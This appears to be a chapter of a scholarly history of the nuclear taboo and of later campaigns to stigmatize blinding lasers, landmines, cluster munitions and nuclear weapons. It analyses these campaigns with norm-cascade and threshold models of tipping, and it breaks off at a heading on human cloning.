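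The Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical reasons for caution. They thought the stockpile was too small to use any of it in Asia when Europe mattered more, and they feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. That November, a State Department officer wrote that world opinion would react quite differently to an atomic strike than to ordinary bombing, even if the strike did no more damage, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

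One episode comes close to the hard test for a taboo, which is whether a leader will refuse to hit a good target. As Tannenwald retells it, some of Truman's advisers wanted to destroy a large dam on the Yalu River. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, flew over it and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which barely scarred the surface. Vandenberg reported that only nuclear weapons would work, and Truman refused to use them. The story comes from the memoirs of Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, who told it decades later. The Yalu forms the border with China, so Truman may have feared a wider war. But American aircraft bombed the river's power plants with conventional weapons in June 1952, so the location alone did not rule out an attack.

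The military was also poorly prepared to use atomic weapons on a battlefield, which was another obstacle. Hardly any troops had trained for it, and practice runs in autumn 1951 showed how hard it was to find massed enemy soldiers in time to bomb them. Tannenwald attributes some of this lack of preparation to Truman's reluctance to plan for nuclear war, much as Roosevelt's dislike of gas had left the army unready to use it.

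Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with fewer qualms about using atomic weapons. At the February meeting where Dulles attacked the "false distinction", Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the Kaesong area, full of Chinese and North Korean troops, would make a good target for tactical atomic weapons. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it unwise even to raise the idea with the allies yet. By the end of March Eisenhower conceded that Korea had few good tactical targets but said the weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting* (1953). In May General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, outlined a plan to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons, which would have broken the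 taboos on both chemical and nuclear weapons.

The armistice came before anyone had to carry out the plan. Tannenwald accepts that this was partly luck, and that the Chinese settled for reasons of their own. She replies that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb, which left time for other things to happen. That is plausible for the spring of 1953, when Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out the bomb for the present. But delaying a decision is much weaker evidence of a taboo than refusing to use the bomb, and the council had approved the contingency plan.

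The third pathway is repeated non-use, which Tannenwald compares to the way custom becomes obligation in international law. Military leaders saw this happening at the time. Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Pentagon's special weapons project, had argued for using the bomb in Korea to show that the United States would use any weapon it had. In 1953, a new group of Joint Chiefs complained about the precedent set by not using it there.

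T. V. Paul agrees that precedent matters but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In Paul's account, governments know how terrible the effects of nuclear use would be, and they expect other countries to regard whoever breaks the tradition as reckless or cruel. Each year of non-use increases the damage a violator's reputation would suffer. A government can therefore keep to the tradition entirely out of self-interest, while maintaining war plans and a policy that allows first use, which would look strange under a real taboo. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a similar case for prudence, and adds that a tradition, unlike a taboo, breaks easily after one violation.

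Tannenwald replies that officials spoke of a taboo with a sense of obligation, and that using nuclear weapons would damage a country's reputation only if others already thought it was wrong. She expects that if a rogue state used one nuclear weapon, the United States would have strong reasons to respond with conventional weapons and preserve the taboo. But she concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives many violations. Paul's theory fits Dulles and Nixon well, since both worried about what others would think, but it fits less well with officials who said in private that they would never recommend using nuclear weapons first, even while official policy threatened to do so.

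### The attempt to make the bomb ordinary

In April 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" on atomic weapons, and after the Korean armistice the Eisenhower administration began a policy of conventionalization, or treating them like other weapons. Atomic weapons seemed cheaper than large armies, and the threat to use them would deter the Soviets only if the Soviets believed it. Engineers were also producing bombs small enough for battlefields, while hydrogen bombs were making all-out nuclear war look senseless.

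The council discussed a draft of its new security policy on October 7, 1953. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows that members spent most of the meeting arguing about whether the country could afford its defenses. Then Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, asked whether the government meant to use the nuclear weapons it was spending so much on. Admiral Radford asked whether American forces could launch them from bases where no foreign government had a say. Eisenhower answered that the military should count on using them in a general war but not in "minor affairs", and that announcing a decision to use them would upset the whole world. Dulles repeated the view that the government must somehow "remove the taboo".

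The final paper, NSC 162/2, contained the sentence about treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what it meant. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, gave the diplomats' reading, which was that the sentence let the military plan on having the weapons but did not decide that the United States would use them in any given war. In this reading, the president should judge each case, asking whether nuclear use would spread the fighting or lose the country its allies. This set nuclear weapons apart from munitions such as artillery, which nobody would have thought needed such a judgment.

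The policy largely succeeded in military planning. All the services prepared to use nuclear weapons, and the United States shipped many of the smaller ones to Europe. In December 1954 NATO authorized its commanders to plan on using nuclear weapons promptly against a Soviet attack, even a non-nuclear one.

The allies were much less willing to treat the bomb as ordinary in public. When American, British and French leaders met in Bermuda in December 1953, the British and French resisted any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the Communists restarted the Korean War. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Dulles's report on the Bermuda talks. Winston Churchill predicted worldwide revulsion if the United States used the bomb first, and said the British feared Soviet retaliation against their cities. In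 a last conversation with Eisenhower, though, Churchill seemed less worried about use than about an announcement, and advised him to plan for using the weapons without talking about it. Eisenhower, who had just given a speech at the United Nations on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, saw the point, but a government cannot make a weapon seem ordinary by keeping quiet about it.

At a press conference in December 1954, during the first Taiwan Strait crisis, over islands that Chinese Nationalists held off the mainland, Dulles said American policy would gradually include atomic weapons "as conventional weapons for tactical purposes". The following March, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them against military targets as one would use a bullet. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957, Dulles wrote that new designs could confine the blast and radiation largely to the target.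 Defenders of gas had made a similar claim in the 1920s. The first crisis eased in 1955 and a second passed in 1958, both without nuclear use, which extended the record of non-use that Dulles wanted to break.

By 1957 the campaign was failing inside the government too. In May the council considered wording that would have treated nuclear weapons as conventional "from a military point of view". The State Department objected that threatened countries might refuse American help and that the United States might lose its "moral leadership" by seeming committed to excessive force (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957). Dulles told the same meeting that world opinion was not ready. He said that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought nuclear use wrong on religious grounds, and that a country that used the weapons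 in a local conflict would look as ruthless as Germany once had. In August 1958 Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion. His administration had still not settled how to plan for using them when he left office in January 1961.

Tannenwald attributes this failure mostly to public opinion. The allies' fear of becoming a battlefield must have mattered as well, though that is closer to deterrence than to a taboo. The policy also contradicted itself, because the administration wanted the Soviets to find nuclear weapons uniquely terrifying and everyone else to find them normal. Using one in war would have been the surest way to end their special status, as Nichols had understood, but by then the political damage would have been too great.

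### Fallout and the movement against testing

The last pathway is pressure from society, which became strong only after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific frightened people around the world in 1954. Scientists had already found that nuclear tests left strontium-90, which is radioactive and can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk. Protest spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy bought newspaper advertisements in the United States, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament held mass meetings in Britain, and some activists sailed into the test zones. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, broadcast radio appeals against testing from 1957.

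The movement changed how people thought of nuclear weapons. In 1945 people saw them as very large explosives. By the late 1950s many people saw them as a poison that drifted across borders and got into children's milk, which made them seem more like chemical and biological weapons. Governments took the movement seriously enough to watch peace groups, try to disrupt scientists' meetings and suppress information about radiation. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing under public pressure.

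The largest protests, however, were against nuclear tests, and a person who objected to radioactive milk did not necessarily object to using the bomb in war. Eisenhower and Dulles were also complaining about a taboo in early 1953, before the mass protests began, which suggests that the movement did not create it. The earlier influences were news from Hiroshima, Truman's decisions, the allies' fears and Soviet propaganda, which Dulles specifically blamed. American polls did not show majorities against first use until the mid-1950s. The movement probably did less to start the taboo than to defeat efforts to treat nuclear weapons as conventional ones, which was still a considerable achievement.

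### Rules that stopped short of a ban

In the 1960s governments began to write parts of the restraint into agreements. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere under the test ban of 1963, which Tannenwald notes was the first treaty to ban testing a weapon. But it allowed underground tests, and France and China, which did not join, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

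Newly independent countries pressed for more. In 1961 the General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would be a crime against humanity, and it later passed similar resolutions over American opposition. The resolutions were not binding, but they made the nuclear powers keep defending their policies. In 1967 Latin American governments agreed on a nuclear-free zone, which Mexico had proposed. It brought the first legal limit the United States accepted on its right to use nuclear weapons. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries giving up the bomb wanted promises that nobody would use it on them. American arms control officials favored offering some assurance, partly to hold off a stricter demand that the United States never use nuclear weapons first. In 1978 the nuclear powers issued assurances to non-nuclear members of the treaty, but these were political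 statements with no legal force.

Self-interest explains much of this. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders could see that a nuclear war would ruin both countries, and fewer nuclear states meant fewer ways for such a war to start. Tannenwald agrees that the stalemate strengthened the taboo but argues that it came too late to have created the taboo. She adds that the superpowers would not have negotiated so many rules if they had trusted deterrence to work by itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped by slowing the spread of the weapons, which gave the taboo time to take hold.

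Opposition to the neutron bomb shows how protective people had become of the line between nuclear and conventional war. This small weapon produced more radiation and less blast than an ordinary nuclear warhead, so NATO could in principle have used it against tanks with less damage to nearby towns. Critics feared that a more usable nuclear weapon would blur the line. After protests in 1977 and 1978, President Carter decided not to go ahead with it. Schelling's theory explains the opposition as well as Tannenwald's does, since people who rely on a clear line have good reason to oppose anything that blurs it.

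Millions of people demonstrated against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and American Catholic bishops challenged the morality of deterrence. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The first half of that sentence makes a practical point and the second half sounds like a moral rule, which may be why both men could sign it. The statement did not forbid either side to use nuclear weapons, and NATO kept its policy of possible first use. It cannot have created the restraint, because neither side had used a nuclear weapon for forty years. It mattered because the leaders of both superpowers were now jointly and publicly saying roughly the opposite of what Eisenhower and Dulles had tried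 to persuade the world to believe.

### Vietnam

Vietnam is a better test of the taboo than the 1950s crises because the United States fought for years and lost. In March 1964, the Joint Chiefs told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that nuclear attacks would be much more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that fear of nuclear retaliation was not a prominent concern. But President Johnson's advisers did worry that using the bomb would bring China into the war, and then perhaps the Soviet Union, and a realist can explain their restraint by that worry.

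Tannenwald points to how officials avoided the subject altogether. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, gave State Department planners a talk on small nuclear weapons. He described devices in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so no nuclear effects would reach the target. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners found the ideas technically interesting but rejected all of them. Cohen concluded that they could not accept setting off a nuclear explosive "in anger", wherever it happened and whatever it did. Concern for civilians does not easily explain their reaction. It could reflect a taboo or the defense of a focal point, and people who held the taboo would probably not have distinguished between the two.

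In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops besieged an American garrison at Khe Sanh. At the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington soon shut the group down for fear of a leak, but rumors spread anyway and caused an outcry. President Johnson had repeatedly asked for assurances that conventional forces could hold the base, because he did not want to have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

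Richard Nixon had no such scruples about using nuclear weapons. He later wrote that before taking office he had considered a "knockout blow" against North Vietnam, either with nuclear weapons or by bombing its dikes, and had rejected both because of the uproar they would cause. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides planned Duck Hook, a massive bombing operation, possibly including nuclear strikes on the passes along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. An even more secret study examined nuclear attacks on the railways from China. Nixon kept the planning from his secretaries of state and defense, then canceled the operation after huge antiwar protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, which is hard to reconcile with the planning.

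Secret plans like these are the most obvious objection to the idea of a taboo. People do not usually draw up detailed plans for something unthinkable, and the United States also kept thousands of warheads ready. Tannenwald answers first that deterrence requires threats an enemy will believe, so a government that dreads using the bomb may build more weapons and write more elaborate plans to hide its reluctance. Her second answer is that planners do not decide whether to use the bomb. McNamara said he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first and that both had agreed, while their official strategy threatened first use. The weakness of this argument is that almost no amount of planning could then count against the taboo. The secrecy is better evidence for it, since Westmoreland's superiors and Nixon both expected disgrace if the public found out.

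McNamara and Nixon also show that the same restraint can have different sources. At a conference in 1997, McNamara insisted that world opinion had "nothing whatever" to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, which he said would have been militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. He probably understated the effect of public opposition on the Johnson administration. Nixon's restraint came almost entirely from public opposition, which shows that a taboo can restrain a president who does not share it if enough other people do.

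### The Gulf War

When the United States fought Iraq in 1991, the Soviet threat had receded, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes in the desert could have hit troops far from any town. American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Military planners studied some nuclear options, but senior political leaders never debated them. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said of nuclear use that "we just don't do things like that". In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not reply with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas. Officials kept the decision secret and hinted at the opposite to deter Iraq.

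The Gulf War was a weak test of the taboo, since the United States won easily without the bomb. Tannenwald answers that the country had such strong conventional forces partly because earlier governments had wanted alternatives to weapons they were unwilling to use. That may be true, but any great power would have wanted good conventional forces. Bush's decision to rule out nuclear retaliation before anyone knew how the war would go is stronger evidence.

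The war was destructive even without nuclear weapons. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to small nuclear weapons, and bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Many civilians later died of disease and lack of clean water. Officials reassured the public that they could do equivalent damage without the bomb, which suggests that by then people objected more to the kind of weapon than to the destruction.

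Most of the evidence for the taboo's growth is American. The Soviet Union built up its conventional forces in the late 1960s to avoid having to use nuclear weapons first in Europe, but that could have been prudence. The historian Avner Cohen thinks Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider using nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973 partly because of moral inhibition. Nobody has comparable minutes from Moscow or Beijing, and the taboo may have been weaker where leaders did not have to worry about voters.

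### Restraint before law

The nuclear taboo formed long before a treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons in 2017. Politicians could cite early law against gas, but for nuclear weapons they had the record of non-use to cite instead. Nuclear treaties mostly protected a restraint that already existed.

Campaigners deserve more credit here than in the history of gas, especially for the test ban and for defeating efforts to treat nuclear weapons as conventional ones. But they were not the first cause of the taboo, and the Soviet Union's self-interested campaign reached American leaders earlier. Declarations that asked for a change in behavior, like Dulles's, failed, while those that described non-use as the proper state of affairs were consistent with what states did.

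The record of non-use depended on a few decisions that might have gone differently. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. When Truman had to decide in 1950 whether to use nuclear weapons again, they had gone unused for only five years, and he had seen the photographs from Japan.

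## Campaigns that set out to stigmatize weapons, 1995 to 2017

Nobody designed the taboo on gas, and many of the people who helped create the nuclear taboo had other aims. After the Cold War, activists and some smaller governments tried to create such taboos deliberately. They aimed to stigmatize a chosen weapon and write a treaty strict enough to embarrass even countries that did not join. Governments agreed on treaties against blinding lasers in 1995, landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The treaties worked best against weapons that armies could most easily do without.

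### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s engineers could build a laser that a soldier could carry and use to permanently blind a person from far away. The US Army was developing one that fitted onto a rifle, officially for use against enemy sights and sensors, and in 1995 a Chinese state company offered a blinding laser for sale. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then spent several years consulting eye doctors, lawyers and military officers, and argued that sudden, incurable blindness was a crueler injury than war required. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programs. That September the Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently.

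On October 13, 1995, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, agreed on a protocol that forbids using laser weapons designed to blind people permanently or supplying them to anyone. The rule is narrow, and armies may still dazzle people temporarily, destroy sensors, and use range-finding lasers that might blind someone by accident. All five permanent members of the Security Council eventually joined the protocol, including the United States in 2009.

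The protocol on blinding lasers, like the Hague ban on gas shells, came before armies had the weapon in large numbers. Apparently no army has made blinding lasers regular equipment since. This is encouraging but not strong evidence of a taboo, because soldiers have easier ways to stop an enemy, and no government has fought a war in which it badly needed to blind people.

### Landmines

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or comes near it, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In October 1992 six organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on mines in May 1996, but any of them could block a ban. That October Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised a conference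 in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines.

Supporters negotiated the treaty outside the CCW, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not join. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which bans using, making, storing and supplying antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear them.

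Richard Price, the historian of the gas taboo, studied the campaign against landmines in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*, and identified four techniques. The campaigners began by setting the agenda. Governments had treated mines as a technical question for soldiers, but surgeons and mine clearers led people to see them as a humanitarian emergency by publishing casualty figures and photographs of amputees. Some of the campaign's numbers were unreliable. Campaigners often said that 100 million mines were in the ground, but later estimates were considerably lower.

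The organizers also built networks of national campaigns in dozens of countries, which shared information and lobbied their own governments. They worked closely with sympathetic officials in Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa, and some governments put campaigners on their delegations.

The campaign against landmines took its main moral argument from the existing laws of war, a tactic known as grafting. Those laws already forbade attacks on civilians and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, so campaigners could present the ban as a consequence of rules that every army claimed to follow. Such connections are seldom obvious until someone argues for them, as *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) shows with the example of female genital mutilation. Opponents of the practice made little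 progress while people called it "female circumcision", because most people accepted male circumcision. They did better after they renamed it and tied their cause to the existing campaign against violence toward women.

The last technique was to shift the burden of proof by asking governments to explain in public why they needed mines. Many officials found they had no good answer. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study by military officers who had reviewed past wars and found little evidence that mines had much effect on the outcome. That April, fifteen retired American commanders endorsed a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War. The landmine campaigners shifted the burden of proof in about five years, while armies were still laying mines, whereas in Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo it shifted over many years of non-use.

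### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink used landmines and women's suffrage to describe how norms spread among states. In their account, a successful norm goes through three stages, and different people promote it for different reasons at each stage.

When a norm is emerging, its promoters, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt it, usually through an organization. They act mostly out of empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

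If enough governments accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins. Activists, international organizations and the governments that have adopted the norm now press the others to follow, using praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. The late adopters may have no domestic movement demanding the change. They follow because they want other countries and their own citizens to see them as legitimate, they want to belong, and their leaders like to be well thought of.

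The final stage is internalization, in which lawyers, officers and civil servants learn the norm in training and then apply it out of habit. For example, few people now debate whether armies may shoot at medics.

Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm. Women's suffrage fits this pattern well. Twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, all under strong domestic pressure. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. By May 1997 about sixty states, again close to a third, supported a ban on landmines.

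Which states adopt the norm also matters. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither makes nor uses mines would not count. Britain and France, which both made mines, came out in support of the treaty in mid-1997. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine treaty did without the United States.

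The estimate of a third is much less solid than its fame suggests, because it rests mainly on two cases and researchers located the tipping point in each afterward. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens or can predict when it will. In the landmine case, Axworthy had set a deadline for signing more than a year in advance, so a rush of support in late 1997 was likely whether or not anything had tipped. That December, 122 states signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 "ratified" it, but ratification commits a government to far more than a signature does.

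### How one government can stop a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already modeled tipping mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the share of the crowd that must be rioting before that person joins in. Let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

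Suppose ten governments are considering a treaty. Government A will sign even if nobody else does, B will sign once one other has, C once two have, and so on up to J, which waits for all nine others. A's signature leads B to sign, B's leads C to sign, and this continues until all ten have signed.

Now suppose an election makes government D slightly more cautious, so that it waits for four signatures rather than three. A, B and C still sign, but every other government is waiting for more than three signatures, so no one else joins.

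| Governments that have signed | Governments willing to sign at that number, originally | After D's threshold rises from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a cascade reaches everyone only if, at every step, more actors are willing to take part than are already doing so. In the altered example, this condition fails when three actors are taking part.

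The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of signatories falls from ten to three. For this reason, Granovetter warns against inferring what people believe from what a crowd does. A hundred governments may join a treaty without caring deeply about it, and a treaty that failed may have had nearly as much sympathy behind it. The example also shows why campaigners spend so much effort on single governments. Persuading any one of the seven holdouts to sign early would bring the total to four and restart the cascade.

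Real governments are less predictable than the ones in this example. Macy and Evtushenko found that cascades become less fragile when actors sometimes join or leave without regard to their thresholds, because someone occasionally joins by chance when the cascade would otherwise stall. Elections can produce such chance decisions. Britain and France both changed governments in the spring of 1997, shortly before they backed the landmine treaty, and the campaign had little to do with either result.

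### Tipping in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on tipping points, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They could see only what their partner had typed. Every group soon settled on one name.

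The researchers then added people who always used a different name. In five groups, these people made up less than 25 percent of participants, and by the last round an average of only about 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, they made up between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the ordinary participants switched. Two of the groups differed by only one added person, and most ordinary participants switched only in the group with the extra person.

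The result is good evidence that tipping points exist, which earlier studies had mostly inferred from models or from history. But Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 percent threshold to hold everywhere, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds for states. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they all had equal influence. A government that gives up landmines loses a means of defense, and it knows which powerful neighbors have kept theirs. Agreeing on a name was also a coordination problem, unlike forming a taboo, because participants had to match their partners to get paid, whereas a state may do better by being the only one to keep a weapon.

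*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) shows how much the tipping point depends on what people stand to gain or lose. The experiment put 1,020 participants into 54 small societies whose members chose between blue and green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, but over time each person's payoff switched to favor green. Anyone who failed to match a partner still paid a penalty, which was larger when more people were choosing the partner's color. If b is the benefit of switching and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.5(b/p). When the benefit is 40 percent of the penalty, the society tips once 30 percent of its members have switched. The model correctly predicted whether the old norm would survive in 96 percent of the societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high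 and got stuck with a color they no longer wanted.

Andreoni and colleagues studied changes that would benefit everyone, but the formula also suggests what happens when some would lose. If a government would lose by giving up a weapon, b is negative, and the government will not give it up until more than half of the others have. If the loss is greater than the penalty, it never will. Campaigners who stigmatize a weapon are trying to raise the penalty. In this model, a higher penalty lowers a reluctant government's threshold toward one half but never below it, so stigma could get such a government to give up the weapon only after most others had.

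### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then act like landmines. Israel fired huge numbers of them into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah. That November, when the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway started separate talks, as Canada had done for mines. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December.

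Campaigners against cluster munitions again built on an existing taboo, this time a closer one, by arguing that unexploded bomblets did the same harm as the landmines most governments had already banned. The Convention on Cluster Munitions copied the landmine treaty's ten-year deadline for clearing land, but gave members eight years to destroy their stocks, twice as long as the earlier treaty. Its drafters also made concessions. The treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, provided that each bomblet can find a single target and disable itself if it fails to explode. Members may also fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO countries. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster weapons, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them all up in the last days of the Dublin talks.

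Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the cascades of states joining the landmine and cluster munition bans began earlier than the standard theory predicts, and for different reasons. Governments joined early because they wanted to be leaders and campaigners praised them for it. Shaming reluctant states and copying other states mattered less at that stage. Petrova even thinks that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped these norms spread. That is plausible, since Canada or Norway would have had less chance to lead if the United States had led. But a government that signs to win praise has not necessarily changed its mind about the weapon, and praise will matter little to it if it later faces an invasion. Several of Russia's neighbors have since withdrawn from the landmine treaty.

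### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty knew from the start that no nuclear power would sign it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, borrowed its approach from the landmine campaign. It worked with governments such as Austria and Mexico to try to shift the discussion from deterrence to what nuclear explosions do to people. After three conferences on that subject in 2013 and 2014, Austria issued a pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred governments endorsed it.

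On July 7, 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and almost all of their allies did not take part. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's.

Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons tried to extend the stigma from using nuclear weapons to owning them and to the policy of deterrence. They hoped the pressure would work indirectly, by making banks reluctant to finance the manufacturers and by giving critics in allied countries something to cite. The United States, Britain and France replied that they would never join. Supporters have never had a very good answer to the objection from defenders of deterrence that this kind of pressure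 works only on governments that have to listen to public criticism, so the ban might weaken the democracies and leave Russian and Chinese weapons untouched.

Kawasaki (2026) reports in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a preview of the treaty's first review conference, that 75 states had joined by September 2026 and another 25 had signed without ratifying. Together they make up more than half of the world's countries. If a third of all states were enough to tip a norm, this one should have tipped long ago. Yet membership has grown by only about 25 since late 2020, when the fiftieth ratification allowed the treaty to take effect, and no nuclear power has joined. Finnemore and Sikkink could reply that the nuclear powers are the critical states here. That would make their theory consistent with the slow growth, but it would also mean that we can learn very little from the number of members.

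The review conference opened in New York on November 30, 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify and warned that nuclear risks were rising (UN News, carried by allAfrica, 2026). On December 4 the members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

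In the declaration, the treaty's members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also expressed alarm that countries were relying more on deterrence and modernizing their arsenals. After nine years, the members thought the countries the treaty was meant to stigmatize were moving in the wrong direction.

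### Would these weapons have gone anyway?

Scholars of weapon bans mostly study campaigns that produced a treaty, which creates a selection problem. In the 1970s Sweden and other governments tried to restrict fuel-air explosives and some kinds of rifle ammunition. Their proposals produced no ban, and coalition forces used fuel-air explosives in Iraq in 1991. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the temperance movement never reached an international tipping point, although many of its organizers also worked on the suffrage campaign. They suggest that campaigns do better when they protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. That description fits fuel-air explosives dropped near a town as well as mines, so it does not by itself explain why the campaign against mines produced a ban and the earlier proposals did not.

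Military value seems to explain more. Blinding lasers were new and easy to replace. Retired generals said publicly that they could manage without antipersonnel mines, and the mine treaty let armies keep anti-vehicle mines. Cluster munitions were more useful, and fewer states signed the treaty banning them. Nuclear-armed states value their nuclear weapons most of all, and none has joined the treaty banning them. Campaigners can fairly answer that usefulness is partly a matter of opinion, and that armies called mines essential until they had to prove it. Still, the same techniques seem unlikely to have worked as well against artillery.

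The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. Their conduct is the best test of whether the stigma reached beyond the members, and the results are mixed. Open trade in antipersonnel mines had almost ended by the late 1990s, even among countries that never joined. The United States used no antipersonnel mines for decades after 1991, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and it stopped making them in 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that American officials felt they had to justify keeping mines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had thought mines were wrong.

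The treaty does not account for all of this. Congress halted American mine exports in October 1992, the month the international campaign began, and the United States had little reason to lay mines in the wars it fought afterward. Countries that did have a reason often laid them. Russia mined parts of Chechnya, India and Pakistan mined their border during the crisis of 2001–02, and Myanmar's army never stopped laying mines.

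Countries outside the treaty have shown even less restraint with cluster munitions. Russia and Syria used them repeatedly in the Syrian war. The United States was more careful. Its only reported use between 2003 and 2017 was a strike in Yemen in 2009, and in 2016 it held up a shipment to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties there. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that from 2019 American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon dropped that deadline in November 2017 because it did not have enough replacements and did not want to be without the weapons in a major war.

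## Human cloning, 1997 to 2026

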